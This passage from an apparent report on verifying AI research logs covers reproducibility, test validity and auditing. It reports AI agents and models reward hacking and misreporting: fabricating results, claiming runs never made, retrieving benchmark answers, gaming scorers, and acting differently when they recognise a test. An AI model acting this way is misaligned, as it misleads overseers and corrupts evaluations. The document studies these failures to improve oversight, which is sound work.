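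Zhu and Zhang first attributed the mismatches to overnight changes. They then repeated the test five times a day on two days. A median of 80.5% of rankings matched between rounds on the same day, and 80.0% between rounds on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference. A second series, over five days, gave similar figures. Models from four providers matched their own rankings between 74% and 88% of the time. One of these providers, DeepSeek, supplies a system version identifier. The identifier stayed constant throughout, but only 88% of the rankings matched. A log should record such identifiers, but a peer can't take a constant one as evidence of constant behaviour.

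### What self-hosting repaired

The researchers also ran an open-weight model on their own server. They recorded the hash of the weights and used software designed to make each answer independent of the rest of the batch.

| | Quiet server | Server also handling eight other streams of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings that matched, among well-formed replies | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| Rankings that matched, counting malformed replies as mismatches | 92.8% | 83.0% |

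Self-hosting removed most of the noise while the server was quiet, but even the best figure was below the 99% that the second campaign required. Under load, the model was about as inconsistent as the commercial services, so a busy server is enough to cause this much inconsistency, although Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it is the cause at commercial providers. They tested one model on one type of hardware, and other set-ups may do better or worse. Self-hosting also can't correct a bias towards certain labels or create differences between four equally correct solutions.

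*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) is more optimistic about exact reproduction, calling it "a tractable engineering problem" and citing projects that have achieved it with some loss of speed. A weight-holding environment seems a good place to try, since the host controls the server's other load. The log could record that load, so that a peer who reruns a test and gets a different answer can check whether the server was busier during the rerun.

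Many studies won't need exact reproduction. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of noise mainly affects word fragments with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly affects those with probabilities close to 0 or 1. A test with clear right answers should therefore give steadier results than Zhu and Zhang's. They acknowledge that their choice of problems made the ranking unusually hard. Requiring all ten places to match is also a strict standard. In the second campaign, the observer's top choice matched in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of the comparisons between pairs of solutions gave the same result. The researchers couldn't switch to either of these looser measures afterwards because they had chosen the strict one in advance.

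Their main advice is to measure the noise before setting a threshold. A pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that neither threshold was achievable. They also suggest combining several rankings into one. In a simulation, two combined rankings were identical 98% of the time when each was based on five requests, compared with about 80% for rankings from single requests. The plan has to state how many requests go into each combined ranking, since a team could otherwise keep adding requests until it liked the answer.

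### From a score to a concept

A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang tested their observer on solutions with deliberate errors of known size. It usually ranked the correct solution above the wrong ones, but its success depended more on the kind of error than on the size. For one group of large errors, in which a number was off by one, it ranked the correct solution higher only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its rankings were therefore not a valid measure of how wrong each solution was.

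In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and many that companies built for themselves.

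Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its creators recommended it for studying "informal reasoning", but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic to answer correctly. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but want more support for any claim about logical reasoning. A log of a GSM8K study could contain every question and answer and still reveal little about whether leaked problems affected the scores, because the leak would have happened during training, before the log began.

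Validity can be harder to judge in safety research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from MASK, a test that counts a model as dishonest if it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 got a lower honesty score than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it was more likely to follow instructions to write things it had called false, such as claims that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but treated the requests as fairly harmless.

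Readers will disagree about whether this is lying or just writing what was requested. Two peers could therefore agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about whether the model had become less honest. They would learn more from a second test that distinguishes the two, for example by comparing the model's answers to users who sincerely want the truth with its answers to users who have asked for fiction.

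### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 746 conversations and agent sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

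These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that a model thinks about tests unprompted, or that it acts differently when it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers, and another in which similar changes altered how often a model took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently are only weakly linked, although its detailed evidence on behaviour comes from one model.

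Part of the disagreement may be about which kind of test the model thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, researchers gave harmful requests to an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its safety. When the researchers inserted remarks of either kind into the model's reasoning, compliance moved in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

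A transcript will reveal that a model recognised a test only if the model mentions it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that anyone monitoring outputs will miss awareness that a model acts on but never states, and a peer reading a log has the same problem. Anthropic looked for such cases in an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that turns a model's internal activations into plain-language descriptions. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, but the tool repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognised a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied with the request anyway.

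These examples don't show how common the problem is, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The descriptions could also be wrong. But the examples suggest that a good log could let a peer apply a better tool years later. If the host keeps the weights and the full transcript, it can pass the same text through the model again and recompute the activations, even if nobody stored the original activation files.

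Researchers can also alter a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behavior changes. In 2025, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal features associated with suspicion that a situation was fake. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Such experiments need white-box access, which most outside evaluators don't have.

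Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how recognisable each test is and publish that alongside the result. A logged study could easily add this measurement because it already has the transcripts. If a test is too recognisable, it may be most honest to report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

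### The logged weights and the product

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, the team may have studied a different version from the one the public uses. It may have been a different checkpoint, as in the o3 example earlier, where the rate of siding with the grader more than doubled between two checkpoints. Products can also differ even when they share the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, run on the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology. A log of research on either one would contain the same hash of the weights.

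If a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a safeguard filter, an older Claude model may take over the conversation. Anthropic tested the whole system with its filters on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the replacement model was sometimes less well aligned. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the previous version, Fable 5, handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in one independent set of tests. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the replacement's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are legitimate, but readers need to know which set they are looking at.

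A company may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A team that studied the model without those instructions could find problems that users of the website rarely meet. But customers who build their own products on the model may not have the website's instructions in them, so the team's setup could be more realistic for those customers.

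Compression can also affect test results. In the enclave prototype described earlier, a compressed model scored more than seven points lower on an exam than a less compressed version. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an open-weight model both through its developer's service and as compressed weights on another company's servers. The developer's service had reasoning switched on and a filter running, while the other had neither. The comparison is useful to people choosing between the two services, but it can't isolate the effect of compression or any other single difference.

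An attested hash can show that a product runs the same weights that were studied. If the enclave that held the model during the study and the servers that run the product both attest to the same hash, nobody has substituted another checkpoint or a compressed copy. The attestation covers the filters, system prompt and settings only if the software measures those as well. If the product's servers provide no attestation, a peer has to rely on the company's statement about which file those servers load.

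If the hashes differ, a peer can't tell from them whether the change was trivial or the model is entirely new. The team would have to rerun at least some of its tests on the product to find out whether the difference matters.

### One analysis, many paths

Researchers usually want to generalize beyond the prompts they tried, and they often rely on a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. The p-value is misleading if they run many tests and report the best one, but a complete log exposes this. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a related problem that can occur even when researchers run only one test.

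"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a researcher who expects the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths test to depend on whether the questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation can be that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees one of these patterns and tests it. A complete log would show only that test, but with different data the researcher would have run a different one and had an equally good explanation for it.

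The same thing could easily happen with a closed model. Suppose a team asks whether a model lies more when it seems that nobody is watching. It logs a single run with prompts about money and prompts about health, reads the answers, notices a difference in the money prompts and tests that. Had the difference been in the health prompts, the team would have tested those. If there is no real effect and the two sets are independent, the chance that the more promising one passes a 5% test is

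1 − 0.95^2

or 9.75%. With ten subjects to choose from, it would be 40%. The log would correctly show one run and one test in either case. A reader can correct for twenty hidden runs after learning that there were twenty, but here there is nothing to count. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, makes this point about a statement from the American Statistical Association. He agrees with the statement that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran, but says they also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data.

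Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is by definition a claim about what would happen if the study were repeated, so the choices the team would have made in those repeats are part of the calculation. They admit that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticise a team for tests it never did. They don't accuse researchers of cheating, and they think it is reasonable to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data. They also say the problem is minor when effects are large and measurements are precise. For example, changing the permitted verdicts in the honesty tests described earlier had such a large effect that a lucky choice between two subgroups is very unlikely to explain it.

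If the log shows that the team finalized its analysis script before anyone viewed the outputs, and then ran it unchanged, the data can't have shaped the choice of test. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers preregistration, stricter thresholds, sensitivity analyses and giving up this approach to significance testing. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices, and a peer with access to the logged outputs could do one without the team's help. A team that still has access to the model can also run a confirmatory test on new prompts.

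Testing a finding on new prompts doesn't show that it holds for other models. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could give results little better than chance on another. A team that used those questions on the second model might have concluded that it couldn't recognise tests. Someone has to repeat the study on each model before the results can support broad claims about "language models".

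Claims that a model never does something are especially hard to generalise. If a log contains 4,000 independent runs with no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.075% at the 95% confidence level, or about 750 incidents in a million conversations. Anthropic has also considered whether a model could deliberately misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it. When it asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, none did so in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing one. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate evasion, but not about rare failures that aren't deliberate.

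### What a critic can find in the record

Logs still help readers judge validity, because most of the problems above are easier to investigate when the evidence has been kept. A reader who suspects that a script counted refusals as lies can't check this from the final percentage alone, but with the transcripts, they can relabel a couple of hundred answers and see whether they get a similar percentage.

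Anthropic similarly rechecked its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The Decoder reports that in at least one case, the model had worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. Better detection software later flagged 11 answers in the multi-agent test that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered 8 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, so readers now know that the correction was small.

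An ordinary log can reveal that a model reported results it never obtained. In one session, the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tool for running code, so there had been no runs. Anthropic used this case to show what its activation tool could detect, but a peer with the log could have caught the false claim just by noticing that the session contained no program execution. This kind of check will matter more as AI agents carry out more of the experiments.

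However, the record has to contain the right things. In one of Zhu and Zhang's follow-ups, the researchers had switched off the observer's extended reasoning, but the setting never reached the provider. The request hash in the log covered the settings that the researchers' code passed to a software library, not the message that the library sent. The failure was obvious because all 100 replies ran into the length limit and were unusable. If the error had changed the answers more subtly, the log would have supported a false description of the experiment. A gateway should therefore hash each request in the form the model receives.

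Zhu and Zhang also found that 19 of their early runs relied on configuration files stored outside the logged folders. Some of those files later changed, so nobody can reconstruct the exact conditions. They treat any conclusion from these runs as exploratory.

### Which claims the log supports

The table assumes a complete, unaltered log that includes the outputs and the analysis code, and a peer who is allowed to read it.

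| Claim | Status | What else a peer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The team did these runs in the environment and got these outputs | Shown | Nothing |
| The published figure follows from the recorded outputs | Shown | Nothing, once the peer has repeated the calculation |
| The team fixed its plan before it knew the results | Partly shown | A list of pilots done elsewhere, or new data collected after the plan |
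| The team would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like | Partly shown, if the script came before the outputs | The same script run on new prompts |
| The same test would give the same result again | Partly shown, if the team logged repeats | A rerun by a third party with access to the weights |
| The score measures deception, or whatever the paper says it measures | Not shown | Another method, such as a different test or independent human graders |
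| The model behaves this way when nobody is testing it | Not shown | Data from real use, or experiments on the model's internals |
| The product uses the weights that the team studied | Partly shown | An attestation from the product's servers with the same hash |
| The product behaves as the studied model did | Not shown | A rerun on the product, with its filters and system prompt |
| The model never does this | Not shown | Many more runs, and monitoring of real use |
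| Other models behave the same way | Not shown | New data from those models |

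## Who reads the log and who acts on it?

A public log can contain evidence of a problem for months before anyone notices. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate issuer called Fina created twelve web certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to the public Certificate Transparency logs described earlier, where anyone could have found them. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), nobody publicly raised the problem until September 2025, about 18 months after the first certificate.

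The certificates could have helped an attacker pose as Cloudflare's service, at least to software that trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used them this way, and Fina said it had made them for internal tests.

Few readers could be better placed than Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates they didn't request. But the monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The alerts were also so noisy that Cloudflare hadn't switched them on for all its domains, and it had too many certificates for its staff to review them all by hand.

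Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports of the problem that outsiders sent through its official channel on 2 and 3 September, and began investigating only after they saw a report on a public mailing list. In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) warned one such list on 3 September that three of the certificates were still valid, and Fina revoked them the next morning.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 will accept a certificate that isn't in any log. A 2019 study found that monitoring services also missed some certificates that were in the logs, so a website owner who searches and finds nothing may be wrongly reassured.

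A log of research on an AI model would be harder to monitor. Cloudflare could have searched for its own address and had an obvious reason to. A peer wouldn't know what to search for to find a suppressed run, and might have no reason to suspect that one exists.

### Fifty-eight letters to medical journals

Readers who find a discrepancy may still be unable to get it corrected. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, in *COMPare* (2019), checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the outcomes each trial's researchers had specified in advance.

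The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the authors hadn't declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
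| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction about its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

*Annals* objected that a trial's original plan can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is reasonable, but the CONSORT reporting standard allows researchers to change outcomes if the paper declares the change. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had no space for every outcome, although its papers reported an average of 2.9 undeclared new ones. It also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

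*JAMA* considered errors in a trial registry mainly the responsibility of the people who run it. Registries can be confusing. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period.

*Annals* also said that the discrepancies it had reviewed didn't change what the trials meant. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether they did, so their work doesn't show that 87% of the trials reached false conclusions. They wanted only to show that the papers broke a standard that the journals were publicly listed as endorsing.

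The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial. The team rejects all six. In one case, the editors had pointed to results from the fourth week of treatment, but the missing outcome was supposed to be measured four weeks after treatment ended. The team is not neutral, but it published its coding sheets so readers can check its assessments. It acknowledges two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

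The researchers had planned to keep checking new trials, but they gave up because the workload was heavy and the journals rejected most of the letters. Unpaid peers who read AI research logs would probably give up too if nobody acted on what they found.

### What agents' records revealed

Logs can show a great deal that scores hide, but they can be too long for people to read in full. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and published the full records, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need about 60 years to read them. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost $2.5 million, while the runs cost about $40,000.

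The researchers therefore used a language model, GPT-5, to search 2,184 of the records. In eight cases, agents on a web research test had found the benchmark's answers online, though some decided not to use them. On a test of reproducing published science, some agents typed in plausible results when they couldn't get the code to run. Agents on an airline customer service test charged the wrong credit card, which an ordinary accuracy score counts the same as declining to answer, even though it is worse for the customer.

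Some low scores were due to obstacles outside the agents' control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into such obstacles in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The most serious discovery was that an agent supplied with the official code for the airline test had real test questions among the worked examples in its instructions. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

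The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation logs for cheating in 2025. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software gave the model credit. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

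Publishing the code and records lets other people look for what the first readers missed. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine set-ups from the leaderboard for ways that answers could reach the agents. They confirmed that four had leaks within the set-up itself. One of the four used programming contest problems, and Kapoor and colleagues hadn't searched its records. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the leaks raised any scores.

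### Language models as readers

Peers have more reason to trust the problems a language model flags in a log than to trust that it flags them all. Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of GPT-5's flags, and the checkers agreed with between 87% and 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. But nobody measured how many problems GPT-5 had missed, which would have meant reading long records that it hadn't flagged. *RSI-Master* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve other models, has the same gap. Human experts recheck every case of cheating that GPT-6 reports, which protects against false accusations but doesn't find the cases it overlooks.

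Automatic checks can miss most of the problems that human reviewers find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automatic checks with a full human review of their company's AI agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the automatic check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems people had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects.

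These samples are small and come from one product. Across 220 conversations, a language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation had passed used neither the scores nor the notes, so the model's notes had no effect.

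A reader also needs to see the part of the record where a fault would appear. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs by a simulated customer support agent. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

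Real research logs are messier than this simulation. Even a result of 0 false alarms in 100 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or 180 false alarms in a log of 5,000 sound runs. Someone would have to read those entries before accusing anyone.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide co-written by staff of the UK and US government institutes and METR, recommends that people read a sample of transcripts themselves and validate any automatic search. In the guide's example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models refuse in many different ways.

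Peers who follow this example to look for selective reporting would need to keep the incomplete runs. Dubois and colleagues removed them before the analysis, which makes sense when studying how a model behaves.

Human readers disagree too. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, two people independently made 117 judgments and agreed on 90 before discussing the rest. Accusing a team of misconduct based on a single reader's judgment, whether human or model, would be unwise.

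### Who should have the duty to read?

At least four kinds of organisation could take on the job, and each has some reason to do it badly.

| Reader | What it could do about a discrepancy | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Refuse, correct or retract the paper | It wants striking papers, and may have to expose its own editors' mistakes |
| Independent auditor | Withhold its approval or publish a critical report | It may depend on the host for fees, access and future work |
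| Government safety institute | Publish its findings and advise regulators | It often needs the host's cooperation, and may have done the study itself |
| Regulator | Demand records and impose fines, where the law allows | It answers to a government that may want its AI industry to succeed |

A journal could do the basic check with the least effort. Goldacre and colleagues point out that a journal can ask authors to explain an apparent discrepancy, while outsiders have to be almost certain before they complain. If papers included the reconciliation table proposed earlier, an editor could check the totals against the log in minutes. But companies and evaluators publish many findings about frontier models on their own websites, where no journal is involved.

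Independent auditors could check those findings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the framework led by AVERI, would have auditors use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. It doesn't set out a system for checking research papers, but an auditor with that access could also compare a published finding with a sealed log.

The framework defines four levels of assurance. It describes the first as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception at the fourth level, but the framework describes the top two levels as unachievable for now. An auditor who can't rule out serious deception also can't be sure that the host has handed over the whole log.

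AVERI's framework proposes several ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to companies, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The framework also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a US board oversees accounting firms.

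Many contributors to the framework work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies. These organisations could get more work if auditing increases, but several of the proposals would restrict what they can do.

Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. METR (2026) took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. Unpaid work is also hard to sustain. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how companies build their models.

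Neither the host nor the research team should choose who reads the log. A journal or funder could pick someone at random from a list of accredited auditors. The auditor would examine every run the paper left out and a random sample of the rest. The auditor's report would appear alongside the paper, whatever its findings.

### Penalties that have been tried

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, requires anyone who submits results to supply a full record of every successful attempt. A language model reads all the records. An attempt scores zero if the agent exploited a loophole, such as looking up the solution online. If the people behind the agent cheated, the organisers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether to accept another.

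The organisers have used these powers. They removed one company's agent because its program contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised publicly. They removed another company's agent because the company had uploaded the test files with it. The company called this an accident, and the organisers invited it to resubmit. In a third case, an agent had downloaded solutions from the internet, so the organisers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

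Submitters can challenge a finding, which matters because automatic readers often make mistakes. The organisers also plan to release the software that reads the records so that people can check their work before submitting it. This is fair to honest teams, but it could also let a dishonest team keep adjusting its records until they passed.

Terminal-Bench requires records only of successful attempts. That suits a leaderboard, where people cheat to succeed, but it wouldn't expose a safety researcher who had dropped unwelcome runs. *RSI-Master* has a rule that would help. When reviewers find cheating in an experiment, they exclude its score from the results but still count the experiment in the total, so a team can't make its record look better by having its worst runs removed.

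Most discrepancies in a research log will probably come from carelessness, so the first penalty should be mild. A journal could attach a public note to the paper, with the authors' reply, and save retraction for cases where the missing runs change the conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues similarly recommend that journals publish online all criticism that meets a basic standard of quality. They think an outside appeals body might also help, but warn that interest groups could abuse it and know of no evidence that it would work. In AI research, a host could abuse such a body by filing large numbers of complaints against an unfriendly research team.

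### What European law requires

The closest legal model for a research log is the European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on research use are due to apply from March 2029. Under them, scientists will work with individual patients' records inside secure processing environments similar to OpenSAFELY. Whoever runs an environment will have to log who had access and what they did, and keep those logs for as long as it takes to verify and audit the work. They must keep the access logs for at least a year.

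A year may be enough to investigate a data leak, but a reader may first question a paper much later. The regulation also doesn't require anyone to compare the logs with what researchers publish.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for people who study AI models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to evaluate them and document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act also allows the European Commission, whose enforcement powers are due to start in August 2026, to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It leaves the detailed arrangements for these evaluations to further rules and doesn't itself require a log of what the experts do. Its logging requirements for high-risk AI systems cover how those systems operate, so they wouldn't produce a record of a visiting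 team's runs.
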